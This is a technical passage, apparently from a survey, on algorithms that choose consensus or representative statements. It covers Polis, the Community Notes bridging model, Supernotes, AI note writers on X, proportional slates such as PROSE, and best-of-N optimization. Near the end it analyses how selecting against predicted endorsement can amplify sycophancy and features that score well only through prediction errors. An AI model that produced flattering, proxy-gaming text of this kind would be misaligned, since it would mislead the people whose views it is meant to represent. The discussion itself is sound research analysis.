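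Both scores ignore group size. For the statement about lower limits near schools, one more agreement in the small cluster raises the Polis score by 6 percent, while one more in the large cluster raises it by less than 2 percent. If the software split the small cluster into two halves with similar views, that side would contribute two factors to the Polis score instead of one, and the enforcement statement would narrowly win. Polis therefore has a version of the cloning problem in which a group is copied instead of a statement.

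Demographic groups are more stable, but they may not match the actual disagreement. If each cluster in the example contained equal shares of men and women, the first statement would have about 74 percent support among both, so a minimum over men and women would select it. This would not protect the 24 people in the small cluster who didn't agree with it. Konya and colleagues reduced this risk by dividing people separately by age, gender, religion, race, education and political party. Support for their final guidelines was at least 70 to 75 percent in every group.

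### The Community Notes model

Twitter, now X, began testing Community Notes in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Contributors rate one another's notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. At first a note needed 84 percent of its ratings to be "helpful". In early 2022 the company replaced this rule with a bridging score that requires no clusters or demographic data.

The method is *matrix factorization*, which film recommendation services use to predict what a viewer will like from the ratings of other viewers. Wojcik and colleagues predict the rating that rater $u$ gives note $n$ as

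$$\hat r_{un}=\mu+i_u+i_n+f_u f_n$$

An unhelpful rating counts as 0 and a helpful one as 1. The constant $\mu$ reflects how generous raters are overall. The rater intercept $i_u$ is high for people who rate most notes helpful. The two factors $f_u$ and $f_n$ place the rater and the note on a single scale of viewpoints, and their product is positive when both fall on the same side of zero. The model learns the positions that best explain who agreed with whom, without a predefined meaning for the scale.

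The note intercept $i_n$ is the remaining approval, which neither the raters' generosity nor their viewpoints explain. Community Notes uses only $i_n$, as one score for everybody, whereas a film service would use the whole formula to recommend different items to different people. Community Notes shows a note to the public if its intercept is at least 0.40 and labels it "not helpful" if the intercept is −0.08 or below. Notes in between need more ratings.

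Peng and Grimmelmann (2024) explain in *Rescuing Counterspeech* why a divisive note scores badly. If the two sides rate a note in opposite ways, a large factor fits the ratings well and the intercept stays small. If both sides like the note, the factor can't account for their ratings, because it would raise the prediction for one side and lower it for the other, so the intercept has to be high.

This account assumes that both sides have rated the note. When only one side has, a high intercept and a large factor fit the ratings equally well. The training method settles the matter with *regularization*, a penalty on large values:

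$$\sum_{u,n}(r_{un}-\hat r_{un})^2+0.15\,(i_u^2+i_n^2+\mu^2)+0.03\,(f_u^2+f_n^2)$$

The penalty is five times as heavy on the intercepts as on the factors, so the model explains ratings by viewpoint wherever it can.

A simplified case shows the effect. Suppose raters sit at +1 or −1 on the viewpoint scale, and $\mu+i_u$ is 0.4 for all of them. A note that gets only helpful ratings needs another 0.6 to bring the prediction up to 1. If all its raters sit at +1, any $i_n$ and $f_n$ that add up to 0.6 will do. The penalty $0.15\,i_n^2+0.03\,f_n^2$ is smallest when the factor does five-sixths of the work:

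| Ratings | Note intercept | Note factor | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides rate it helpful | 0.6 | 0 | Yes |
| One side rates it helpful, the other unhelpful | 0.1 | 0.5 | No |
| Only one side rates it, all helpful | 0.1 | 0.5 | No |

With these numbers, the model treats silence from the other side the same as rejection. Wojcik and colleagues deliberately made this cautious choice because they considered showing a bad note worse than missing a good one.

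The original system also fitted the model twice. After the first fit, it discarded raters whose early ratings matched the provisional labels less than 66 percent of the time, along with some people who had written poorly rated notes. These filters removed roughly half of all raters and ratings. They excluded careless and malicious raters, but may also have excluded careful people who often disagreed with the consensus.

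The formula does not measure whether a note is true, so the company tested the notes on Twitter users who were not contributors. In a December 2021 survey, people who saw a note selected by the model were 41 percent less likely to agree with the misleading claim than people who saw no note. For notes with an 84 percent supermajority, the reduction was 22 percent. Respondents also found the model's notes more helpful than the baselines' notes, by about 10 percentage points among Republicans and 3 among Democrats. The researchers used this survey to choose among several algorithms, so the results probably overstate how well the chosen one performs. In a later survey with new notes, including some below the threshold for display, the reduction in agreement was 26 percent.

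### Whether one dimension of viewpoint is enough

Wojcik and colleagues represented each rater's viewpoint with a single number. Adding a second number reduced prediction error by only about 4 percent in their small early dataset, but they expected to add more numbers as the program grew. X's current system combines several models, each of which still uses one number for viewpoint.

Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, refitted the basic model to 213 million public ratings of 2.3 million notes. To compare versions with different numbers of dimensions, they set aside some ratings from a later and smaller release of the data and predicted them:

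| Viewpoint dimensions | Typical prediction error (ratings run from 0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.377 |
| One | 0.309 |
| Two | 0.290 |
| Three | 0.289 |

The second dimension cut the error by 6 percent and the third by only 0.3 percent. Testing on unseen ratings was essential because, when the researchers shuffled the ratings at random, a second dimension still accounted for about half of the variation in the notes' fitted positions but didn't help predict anything.

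The researchers interpret the first dimension as left versus right and the second as trust in institutions, because notes on COVID and Ukraine have the most extreme positions on the second. The trust label is the weakest part of the work, since they had no direct measure of trust and some of the second dimension tracks region and language. The evidence that a second dimension exists is much stronger. The researchers estimated raters' positions from eight other topics and used them to predict ratings of notes on COVID and Ukraine. On both topics, the second dimension improved the predictions more than the first did.

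A note's position on the second dimension is also associated with whether X publishes it. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided left from right, X published 71.5 percent of those that were also neutral on the second dimension, but only 11.7 percent of those furthest from neutral. For example, a note on vaccines could win support from both left and right but go unpublished because people who distrust health agencies reject it.

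Fitting a second dimension would not get these notes published under the present rule. The intercept decides publication, and theirs are low compared with other notes' whether the model has one dimension or two. A two-dimensional model would only show that people at one end of the second scale support them, and X would need a new rule to use that information. Requiring agreement across both divides would be stricter than the current system. Accepting agreement across either divide would publish the vaccine note, but it would also admit notes that split left from right while drawing agreement across levels of trust in institutions. X now publishes fewer than 1 percent of those. Andreou and Sirivianos leave the choice between these rules open.

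### What the threshold leaves out

The team that developed Supernotes, a system for writing better notes, found that 91 percent of posts with at least one proposed note displayed no note. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026) report a similar figure in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, with a note visible on about 13 percent of such posts, and attribute the low share to a shortage of ratings. Notes that are shown appear an average of 26 hours after the post, but a post typically gets half its reposts in about six hours.

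Andreou and Sirivianos found that X published 27 percent of notes on scams, where both camps can easily agree, but only 7 percent of those on immigration and 6 percent of those on Israel and Gaza. Small languages can also have too few raters. Notes in Greek received a median of 19 ratings, compared with 37 for all notes, and X published 7.8 percent of them, compared with 10.9 percent of all notes. Adjusting for the number of ratings raised the Greek figure to 11.7 percent, so the shortage of raters was the main obstacle.

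A lower threshold would show more notes, but the threshold may also influence how people write and rate. Bertani and colleagues compared the eight months before the switch to bridging with the seven months after it. Under the new rule, a smaller share of notes received a definite label of helpful or unhelpful. Contributors also split less cleanly into two opposing camps. A measure of this split, which would be zero for random ratings, fell from 0.74 to 0.65. But the share of relationships between contributors that were negative rose from 32 to 39 percent.

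A banner in the rating interface told contributors about the new rule, so they may well have adapted to it. The inferred viewpoints became less polarized, even among people active in both periods, but the program was also growing and changing in other ways. The researchers had outside evaluators judge 160 notes, half from each period. The later notes scored higher, but the difference was well within what chance could produce. The researchers chose the notes without regard to whether X had displayed them, so even a clear difference would not have shown that the new rule selects better ones.

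### Supernotes

Many posts without a visible note have several proposed notes that each contain some useful information but lack broad support. In one example from the Supernotes project, a post had three proposed notes, and all three remained at "needs more ratings". The project's 2024 system merges such notes into a new one and predicts whether people with different viewpoints would accept it.

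A language model reads the proposed notes for a post and writes 100 candidate notes. Filters remove unsuitable candidates, and a second model, trained on 2.1 million real ratings, predicts how particular contributors would rate each of the rest. The filters matter because a high predicted rating doesn't guarantee that a candidate is accurate or faithful to the notes it came from.

The predictor has an AUC of 0.85, which means it scores a randomly chosen helpful rating above a randomly chosen unhelpful one 85 percent of the time. As with the digital twins, part of that success could come from predicting which notes are generally popular, so the AUC alone doesn't show how well the model predicts who will object.

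To score a candidate, the system assembles a simulated jury with varied viewpoints and generates a rating from each juror. The researchers got better results by sampling each rating at random from the predicted probabilities than by taking the most likely one. If every juror has a 60 percent chance of finding one candidate helpful and a 95 percent chance of finding another helpful, taking the most likely rating means every juror rates both helpful. With sampling, about 40 jurors in 100 reject the first candidate and about 5 reject the second.

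Taking the most likely rating would also hide the difference between groups that a bridging score should detect. A candidate with a 95 percent chance of approval from one group and 55 percent from the other would appear to have unanimous approval. Sampling preserves such differences, but it can't correct biased probabilities, no matter how large the jury is.

When tested on identifying the best note, the scorer had a precision of 0.7, so about three in ten of its choices were wrong. That may be good enough for picking one of 100 drafts, since several may be nearly as good as the best, but the scorer would be a poor substitute for human raters in deciding what millions of people see.

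The researchers then asked people to compare notes on 100 posts. Participants preferred the Supernote to the best existing note 75.2 percent of the time and rated Supernotes as more helpful. Much of this advantage could come from a language model's fluent writing and from having several notes to draw on. In a follow-up experiment, participants therefore compared Supernotes with summaries that a language model had written without any ranking, and they preferred the Supernotes 61.5 percent of the time. This figure is a better measure of what the predicted ratings add, and it is close to the 59 percent preference that Bakker and colleagues found for their top-scoring candidate over a random one.

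Neither experiment tested Supernotes in the actual Community Notes vote. Someone who prefers one of two notes may still think neither belongs on the post, so the preference rates don't measure how many of the 91 percent of posts would have gained a visible note.

### AI note writers on X

In 2025, Li and colleagues proposed that both people and language models write Community Notes but only people rate them. X then opened an interface that lets outside developers run their own AI writers on the live platform, where human contributors rate the notes.

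Eight AI bots write half of X's Community Notes, according to an Indicator report linked from the outlet's *AI Community Notes tracker*. X's own team reports in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) that AI writers supported an 86 percent increase in the number of notes rated helpful and shown widely. Most of the AI writers' successful notes were on posts for which no person had proposed a note, which suggests that they are mostly not displacing human writers.

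Individual AI writers do fairly well with raters. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) reports a field test in which 13.1 percent of one language model's notes reached helpful status, a higher rate than 84.7 percent of human writers achieved. Yet 18 percent of all human notes in the full sample reached that status, which is possible if a minority of skilled people write many of them. The comparison is unfair to the model in one respect, because its notes arrived later and collected fewer ratings, which the scoring algorithm penalizes.

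Adding human feedback during writing has worked less well so far. X also publishes *collaborative notes*, which AI drafts and then revises in response to contributors' ratings and suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) examined all 19,146 versions of these notes, on 10,600 posts, up to May 2026. Raters found them less helpful than notes written by people alone or by AI alone. This may be because collaborative notes end up on harder posts, or because revising a text to satisfy a series of individual suggestions doesn't make it acceptable to both camps.

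It isn't established whether X trains any AI writer's language model on contributors' ratings, as Li and colleagues proposed. Rater approval does affect AI writers in other ways. According to fg-zettelkasten's (2026) summary of the X team's paper, new writers must pass tests before X admits them, and the number of notes each may submit depends on how well its earlier notes did. X has also released its own writer as open-source software, including code for training models, according to the same summary. Some of the models it describes select which posts should get a note or which drafts to withdraw, so the training code does not show that X trains the text generator on approval.

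Even without such training, quotas that depend on success favor writers whose notes please both camps, so developers have a reason to adjust their prompts to produce such notes. Contributors have limited time and can rate only what someone has written. DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, reports that X itself runs the six AI writers that dominate the program. The company therefore has considerable influence over which corrections reach the raters, much as the developer of a generator does under the veto core.

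## Choosing several statements that represent a population

When a public is deeply divided, there may be no text that both sides approve of, and selecting by a bridging score then gives readers no statement at all. A slate gives different groups different statements. Fish and colleagues designed a procedure for writing a slate of $k$ statements that represents the shared view of every large enough group.

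A group of people who agree with one another is large enough to claim a statement if it contains at least $n/k$ of the $n$ people, where $k$ is the number of statements in the slate. Each statement would represent this many people if the slate divided the population equally. With 100 people and five statements, a group needs at least 20 people.

### What a group can claim

The simplest version of this promise is *justified representation*, which Haris Aziz and colleagues introduced in 2017 for electing committees by approval votes. A slate violates it if at least $n/k$ people all approve of the same statement, yet none of them approves of anything on the slate. Let $A_i$ be the set of statements that person $i$ approves of, and $W$ the slate. Then no group $S$ and statement $\alpha$ may satisfy

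$$|S|\ge \frac{n}{k},\qquad \alpha\in A_i\ \text{ and }\ A_i\cap W=\emptyset\quad\text{for every } i\in S$$

A slate can pass this test and still misrepresent opinion. Suppose two-thirds of people approve of one set of statements, the other third approve of a different set, and the slate has three places. A slate with one statement from the majority's set and two from the minority's would pass, because everyone approves of at least one statement on it.

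*Balanced justified representation* prevents this by assigning each person to one statement, with the same number of people per statement, give or take one. Each of the three statements then has to serve a third of the population, so the majority needs two of them. Fish and colleagues used plain approvals and GPT-4 in the first version of their paper, from 2023, and ratings and GPT-4o in the revised one. Let $u_i(\alpha)$ be person $i$'s rating of statement $\alpha$, and $\omega(i)$ the statement assigned to that person. A slate passes if some balanced assignment leaves no group $S$, statement $\alpha$ and rating $\theta$ with

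$$|S|\ge \frac{n}{k},\qquad u_i(\alpha)\ge\theta\ \text{ and }\ u_i(\omega(i))<\theta\quad\text{for every } i\in S$$

A group has a valid complaint if its members would all rate the same statement at $\theta$ or higher but each rates their assigned statement below $\theta$.

If a group could complain whenever all its members preferred another statement to their own, sometimes no slate would pass. Fish and colleagues give an example with six people in two separate trios and a slate of three. One trio gets at most one statement, and its members' preferences form a cycle, so whichever statement it gets, two of the three would prefer the same other statement. The common threshold $\theta$ rules out complaints like this one, in which one person's rating would rise from 1 to 2 and the other's from 0 to 1.

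The condition guarantees less to small groups than to large ones. A group of exactly $n/k$ people has no valid complaint once one member rates their assigned statement at $\theta$ or higher, so the other members may still be assigned statements they rate poorly. In a larger group, fewer than $n/k$ members can be left below $\theta$, because otherwise those members would have a valid complaint of their own. For example, if 60 people out of 100 all rate a statement at $\theta$ or higher and the slate has five places, at least 41 of them are assigned a statement they rate at $\theta$ or higher.

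### Filling the slate one statement at a time

The algorithm builds the slate in $k$ rounds. In each round, a generative query looks for the statement that maximizes the $n/k$-th highest rating among the remaining people. This is the lowest rating within the group of $n/k$ people who like the statement most. Discriminative queries then identify this group. The algorithm assigns its members to the statement, removes them and starts the next round with everyone else.

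Suppose ten people want a slate of two statements about speed limits, so each statement should represent five of them. Each person rates how well a statement captures their view, from 0 (very poorly) to 6 (exceptionally). For simplicity, there are only four possible statements.

| Statement | People 1–5 | Person 6 | People 7–10 | Fifth-highest rating, all ten people | Fifth-highest rating, people 6–10 |
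|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the limit on every town road | 6 | 4 | 0 | **6** | 0 |
| Keep the present limits, except near schools | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | **5** |
| Enforce the present limits better | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Keep the present limits everywhere | 0 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

The call for lower limits on every town road wins the first round, and people 1 to 5 drop out. Only five people remain, so each statement's fifth-highest rating is now its lowest, and the statement about schools wins. People 7 to 10 would all rather keep the present limits everywhere, but there are only four of them. On a slate of three, a group would need only $10/3$ people, so these four could get their favorite statement chosen.

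The guarantee covers every statement that anyone could write, because the proof doesn't rely on a list of candidates. If a group of at least $n/k$ people would all rate some statement at $\theta$ or higher, the whole group is still present at the start of the first round in which the algorithm removes any of them. That statement's $n/k$-th highest rating is then at least $\theta$. The generative query returns the statement with the highest such rating, so the returned statement's $n/k$-th highest rating is also at least $\theta$. Everyone removed in that round, including at least one member of the group, therefore rates their assigned statement at $\theta$ or higher. The proof assumes that the generator finds the best possible statement and that the predicted ratings are right.

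The generative query also has to include everyone's opinions at once, and a language model can process only a limited amount of text. Smaller queries can miss popular statements. For example, there may be one statement that everybody likes and, for every small set of people, another that only they like. Even a perfect generator, when asked to please a small set, may always return the statement that only its members like. Fish and colleagues prove that if each query covers slightly fewer than $n/k$ people, no number of queries can guarantee a representative slate.

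Real opinions are unlikely to be so unstructured. If opinions are not too complex, querying random samples works with high probability, and the required sample size doesn't depend on the size of the population. But it grows with the fourth power of the slate's size, $k$. For a slate of five, opinions that vary along three dimensions and a one-in-a-million risk of failure, the required sample is about 12,000 people times a constant that the paper doesn't specify. Sampling on that scale would be useful for a national consultation, but not for a study of 100 people.

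### A slate on abortion

Fish and colleagues tried the procedure in August 2024 with 100 US residents, chosen to match the population in gender and 2020 vote. Each participant answered four open questions about abortion, summarized their position in three sentences, and rated five example statements, explaining each rating. This typically took 26 minutes and gave the system far more information about each person than the Habermas Machine gets from a paragraph.

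GPT-4o predicted the ratings without special training. The researchers presented the task as helping someone fill in a survey, gave it the person's written answers and their ratings of four example statements, and asked it to predict their rating of a fifth. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on the seven-point scale. When two true ratings differed, it put them in the right order 86.7 percent of the time. The figure was still 83.3 percent when the ratings came from two people rating the same statement, so GPT-4o was not merely predicting which statements are popular.

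These results look much better than those for digital twins, probably because the survey asked about the topic itself. The test was also fairly easy, because two of the five examples were similar pro-choice statements. People's ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.88, so one rating was a strong predictor of the other. The algorithm compares ratings between people, which is safer with directly predicted ratings than with scores learned from pairs.

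Writing the statements was harder because GPT-4o could write one for a given group but was poor at deciding which people to group together. The researchers therefore used clustering to find groups with similar opinions, had GPT-4o write a statement for each, and kept the statement with the best predicted ratings.

Three of the five statements on the final slate were nearly identical pro-choice statements. Of the other two, one opposed abortion in most cases, and one accepted it after rape or incest or when the mother's life is in danger and called for more education to prevent unwanted pregnancies. Balance requires this repetition because about 60 of the 100 participants gave their highest rating to one of the two pro-choice examples. About eight participants preferred legal abortion in the first trimester with restrictions afterwards, but they were too few to be entitled to a statement,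 and the slate had none for them.

The researchers then recruited 100 new people to rate the slate and another slate of five statements that GPT-4o had written from a single prompt containing all the original responses. For each slate, they assigned 20 people to each statement in the way that gave the highest average rating.

| | Slate from the algorithm | Slate from a single prompt |
|---|---|---|
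| Mean rating of the assigned statement (0–6) | 5.31 | 5.15 |
| People who said it captured their view "exceptionally" | 54 | 50 |
| People who said "excellently" | 30 | 28 |
| People who rated it below "well" | 1 | 3 |
| Largest group found with a shared complaint (20 needed) | 5 | 9 |

This is good evidence that five statements can represent a population's views on abortion, because the ratings came from real people who had no part in writing the slate. Assigning people to statements after seeing their ratings raises both slates' scores, but not by enough to explain why they are so high. The evidence that the algorithm improves on a single prompt is much weaker, because the difference in means is only 0.16 points, on one topic whose main positions any language model could describe.

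The last row doesn't show that either slate satisfies the balanced condition, because the researchers looked for complaints using only the statements on the other slate. A statement nobody has written could still unite 20 dissatisfied people. For important decisions, the researchers suggest letting participants vote on one another's statements alongside the slate, and adopting the slate only if none of those statements gives a large enough group a valid complaint.

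### Paying for statements by the word

Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, call the earlier implementation "largely a proof of concept". One drawback is that someone must fix the number of statements in advance, while their length is unlimited. They instead set a total budget of $B$ words and give each of the $n$ people control of $B/n$ words. A group can claim a statement of $c$ words if it has at least $cn/B$ members. With 100 words and 50 people, a group needs at least five members to claim a ten-word statement. If 90% of people share an opinion, statements of that opinion should take up 90% of the words.

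They also work out what remains of the guarantee when the queries are only approximately right. Their analysis uses four kinds of error:

- Predicted ratings can be wrong by up to $\beta$ points.
- People may rate the generated statement up to $\delta$ points lower than the rating the query asked for.
- The generated statement may have only a fraction $\gamma$ of the supporters that the best one would have.
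- The generator may search only among texts up to a fraction $\mu$ of the permitted length, because GPT-4o often writes less than the limit allows.

They prove that a modified algorithm leaves no group $S$ and statement $\alpha$, with a length of $c(\alpha)$ words, for which

$$|S|\ge\frac{1}{\gamma\mu}\left\lceil\frac{c(\alpha)\,n}{B}\right\rceil,\qquad u_i(\alpha)\ge\theta\ \text{ and }\ u_i(\omega(i))<\theta-(2\beta+\delta)\quad\text{for every } i\in S$$

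With perfect queries, this reduces to the balanced condition, adapted to a word budget. If $\gamma$ is 0.8, $\beta$ is half a point and there are no other errors, a group needs 25 percent more members, and their ratings of their assigned statements must fall more than one point below $\theta$. The prediction error $\beta$ is doubled because the system may underestimate how much the group would like its preferred statement and overestimate how much the group likes its assigned one. Boehmer and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on $2\beta+\delta$.

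The guarantee is weaker in practice than it looks, because $\beta$ is the largest error, not the average. On a scale from 1 to 6, the guarantee is trivially true once $\beta$ reaches 2.5, because $2\beta$ is then the full width of the scale. With an average error of almost a point, as in the abortion study, a few errors of 2.5 or more are quite likely.

Boehmer and colleagues also simulated the errors with 60 artificial people. With perfect queries, no group had a valid complaint about any of the 100 slates. When they allowed rating errors of up to one point and set $\gamma$ and $\mu$ to 0.85, at least one group had a valid complaint about 45 of the slates. Moderate errors therefore often broke the exact condition, but the violations were considerably milder than the theorem permits.

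### PROSE

Boehmer and colleagues built a working version called PROSE (Proportional Slate Engine), which uses GPT-4o for both kinds of query. It needs only some text from each person, not a survey.

PROSE first looks for statements that people are predicted to rate at least 5.5 out of 6, trying long texts before short ones. For each length, GPT-4o writes candidates for several clusters of people with similar opinions. PROSE adds the candidate with the most supporters if their combined word allotments cover its length, then removes the people whose allotments it used. When no candidate qualifies, it lowers the required rating. GPT-4o tended to overrate short, generic statements, so the predicted rating includes a penalty of up to one point for leaving out details of the person's view.

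The researchers tested PROSE on three sets of 80 online drug reviews and on comments from a Polis consultation in which 41 people discussed improving the city of Bowling Green, Kentucky. The word budgets allowed only two words per reviewer and four per Bowling Green participant. One baseline was a version of PROSE with five statements of any length, as in the original procedure. Another clustered the people and wrote a statement for each cluster. The other two used a single prompt to get a whole slate from GPT-4o, one with people's texts and one without.

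The table gives the mean score for people's assigned statements, on a scale from 1 to 6. The figure in brackets is the share of 100 test statements that gave some group a valid complaint.

| Method | Birth control, all ratings equally common | Birth control, extreme and middle ratings only | Obesity drug | Bowling Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROSE | 3.42 (19%) | 3.87 (14%) | 3.39 (10%) | 3.54 (5%) |
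| Five statements of any length | 3.05 (31%) | 3.11 (34%) | 3.20 (20%) | 2.76 (22%) |
| Clustering | 3.14 (30%) | 3.28 (23%) | 3.02 (17%) | 2.79 (37%) |
| Single prompt with people's texts | 2.76 (65%) | 3.10 (36%) | 2.75 (39%) | 3.06 (13%) |
| Single prompt without them | 2.58 (68%) | 2.77 (41%) | 3.15 (19%) | 2.54 (32%) |

PROSE had the highest mean in all 16 comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant at the 5 percent level in 14 of them. It did better than the five-statement version even though that version's slates were two to three times as long. Five statements apparently couldn't cover the range of opinion, so some people had to accept one that suited them badly.

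GPT-4o rather than people scored these slates, using a different prompt that made it reason step by step. Boehmer and colleagues compared both prompts with real votes from 51 people in Bowling Green. With each prompt, 84 percent of them had a higher average score for the comments they had liked than for those they had disliked. This test is lenient because it averages five comments of each kind. The size of the gap between a person's two averages had a correlation of only 0.13 between the prompts. The low correlation makes it less likely that PROSE did well just by fitting the quirks of its judge, but it also means that at least one of the prompts measures the strength of people's preferences poorly.

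The comparison of complaints also favors PROSE, because PROSE had generated the test statements while building its own slate and so could already have included them.

The slates are less impressive than the scores. The first birth control slate has 14 statements, one of which is just the word "Disappointing." Two others differ only in whether the side effects "settle down" or "subside". Six of Bowling Green's 19 statements are about traffic. Boehmer and colleagues explain that a long statement often falls just short of the support it needs at a demanding standard. A shorter statement is then selected with the support of some of the same people, who no longer count toward the long one, leaving it with too few supporters to be selected.

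They also warn that GPT-4o's answers can be biased, made up, or sensitive to the wording of the prompt, and that its statements get worse when a query covers many people with diverse views. They intend the system to inform decisions, not to make them. Each slate took 31 to 65 minutes to produce.

### How the size of the slate affects who counts

In *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation*, Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues (2026) study a chatbot that answers contentious questions by consulting a few simulated people and combining their views. They consider generative queries too slow for a chatbot that has to answer promptly, so they propose a faster way to choose whom to consult. A small model predicts roughly where each simulated person's answer would fall, and a proportional rule picks $k$ of these people before the large model writes anything.

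In tests on a Remesh discussion and a Reddit advice forum, this rule satisfied a criterion related to justified representation more often than ordinary clustering or random choice, for every slate size from three to ten. But its success rate fell as the slates grew, possibly because larger slates must represent smaller groups, for which prediction errors matter more. The researchers measured how well the slates represented simulated people's answers, so the tests can't show whether real people would feel represented.

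One of their examples shows how the slate size $k$ can determine whether a minority is represented. About 80 percent of the simulated people said pension fund managers should be allowed to consider ethical or political factors. On a slate of four, the proportional rule guarantees a place only to groups with at least 25 percent of the population, so the other 20 percent were not guaranteed one. Random choice and ordinary clustering did pick dissenters, but both failed the test because that left too few places for the majority. With five places, the 20 percent would have been just large enough to claim one if they were united. Kraiczy and colleagues let the method's user choose $k$, so the user can exclude a minority without changing the algorithm.

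A larger slate can still be repetitive, because the balanced condition allows repetition and sometimes requires it. Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, propose a rule that avoids near-duplicates as long as it can keep the assignment balanced. They tested it on participants' opinions about protests, written on Remesh. On the two most divisive questions, it typically reduced the share of people who approved of nothing on the slate more than the other rules did, at least for slates of two or three statements. With somewhat larger slates, maximizing variety alone sometimes did better than justified representation.

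### A slate or a single statement

With $k=1$, the algorithm looks for the statement whose lowest rating is highest, which is the egalitarian choice. In the speed limit example, that is the call for better enforcement, which all ten people rate at 3. The slate of two represents everyone better, because five people get a statement they rate at 6 and the other five get a statement they rate at 5. It also shows a reader what the disagreement is about. But four people rate the call for lower limits at 0, and five rate the statement about schools at only 2, so neither statement is common ground.

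The abortion slate is similar. The 20 people assigned to the statement against abortion were very critical of the three pro-choice statements. An assembly that wants to know what the public thinks can use such a slate. But a council that has to set one speed limit can't adopt two incompatible statements, so a guarantee about a single statement, such as the veto core, is more useful to it.

Choosing statements for representation may also mean giving up some agreement. Hafid and colleagues took the most broadly acceptable opinion in each slate and measured its support in the political group that liked it least. Slates based on justified representation scored about the same as slates of the most popular opinions, and lower than slates chosen by a bridging score. The loss on other measures may be small. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025) required justified representation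 when ranking comments about campus protests, and found that this improved representation without harming other measures of the quality of the conversation.

The balanced condition can even exclude common ground. Fish and colleagues describe two people who need a slate of two statements. Each person rates their own personal statement at 3 and the other person's at 0, and both rate two shared statements at 2. The balanced condition requires the two personal statements. An older condition, which adds up each person's ratings of the whole slate, would require the shared ones, because $2+2$ is more than $3+0$. Fish and colleagues prefer the personal statements because they capture each view in more detail, which makes sense if the purpose is to describe opinion. If the purpose is to find agreement, a designer could reserve one place for the statement whose lowest rating is highest. A group would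 then need $n/(k-1)$ people to claim one of the other places.

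## How hard to optimize against predicted endorsement

To write one statement or a slate, a system has to search for text with a high predicted score. It misses statements that people would have liked if it stops too early, but a search that runs too long increasingly turns up statements that score well only because the predictions are wrong.

### Selecting, searching and fine-tuning

The usual method is best-of-N selection, in which the predictions affect only which finished draft people see. Bakker and colleagues drew 16 drafts, the Habermas Machine draws 16 for each simulated election, and Supernotes draws 100 before filtering.

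A system can instead apply the predictions while it writes, comparing possible next words by how well they suit each person. Blair and Larson did this in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*.

Developers can also fine-tune the generator on the predicted scores so that it writes high-scoring text. Li and colleagues proposed this for Community Notes. Bakker and colleagues did something similar. In their second round of data collection, they used their first reward model to choose which drafts people would rate, then trained the final generator partly on the drafts that people rated as well written.

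They still relied mainly on reranking, which let them change the welfare function after training. They also cited earlier systems in which reranking had matched or beaten reinforcement learning. However, people must wait while the system writes and scores all its drafts, which took between 20 seconds and two minutes in their experiments.

Best-of-N also requires less of the reward model. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every output correctly is always optimal for best-of-N, but can do worse than a less accurate one in reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also depends on the spread of the scores, because training gets little signal when the generator's typical outputs all score nearly the same.

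### What reranking added

Bakker and colleagues ran the same fine-tuned generator with and without reranking. Participants agreed more with the reranked statements, with a coefficient of 0.12 (p = 0.011) in a regression that allowed for differences between people and between questions. If the coefficient is in log-odds, as is usual for such a model, reranking raised the odds of a higher rating by about 13 percent. Fine-tuning had a larger effect, with a coefficient of 0.40, or about 49 percent higher odds, compared with the original model given three worked examples.

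On topics absent from the training data, the coefficient for reranking was 0.26 (p = 0.0002), or about 30 percent. The difference between 0.12 and 0.26 is only about 1.6 times its standard error, so this doesn't establish that reranking helps more on unfamiliar topics. The groups also had four people instead of five.

Tessler and colleagues found that selection accounted for most of the endorsement in the Habermas Machine. It isn't clear why selection mattered more there, because the two systems differ in their training data, reward model and rule for combining scores. Selection can achieve little when the drafts are nearly the same. In a published example session on compulsory voting, the full system wrote the winning opening statement, but a version without the simulated election won the second round, in which the revised statements differed only in minor details.

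### How far best-of-N can move the output

Researchers measure how far a method has moved a generator's output with the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*, usually in units called nats. It is zero if every text is as likely as before, and it grows as the method favors texts the generator rarely writes.

For best-of-N, give each draft a quantile $u$, the share of the generator's output that scores below it. A random draft is equally likely to have any quantile between 0 and 1. The highest-scoring of $N$ drafts has density $Nu^{N-1}$, so the divergence is

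$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\int_0^1 Nu^{N-1}\ln\!\left(Nu^{N-1}\right)du=\ln N-\frac{N-1}{N}$$

This is about 1.84 nats for 16 drafts and 3.62 for 100. Even a million drafts reach only 12.8.

The formula assumes that no two drafts tie. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) calculated the divergence for rated news summaries. When the summaries were scored by word overlap, the median divergence was 1.835 at $N=16$, as the formula predicts. With human ratings it was 1.233, and it rose only to 1.266 at $N=64$. We would expect this if about 28 percent of the summaries shared the top rating, since selection can't choose between them.

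Picking one draft out of $N$ can't make any text more than $N$ times as likely as it was under the generator. If the generator writes a bizarre but high-scoring text once in a million drafts, best-of-16 will return it at most 16 times in a million. The same limit holds for a simulated election among 16 drafts. Fine-tuning has no such limit, because it can make a very rare text common.

Protection against common habits is much weaker. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that best-of-N amplifies whatever is overrepresented among the highest-scoring outputs. Suppose 10 percent of all drafts have some feature, but 40 percent of the top-scoring tenth have it. With 16 drafts, the winner comes from the top tenth 81 percent of the time. If the feature is spread evenly within that tenth and within the rest, the winner has it about 34 percent of the time. If the feature doesn't affect real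 endorsement, selection has more than tripled its frequency without making people more likely to endorse the statement.

### Choosing drafts for their errors

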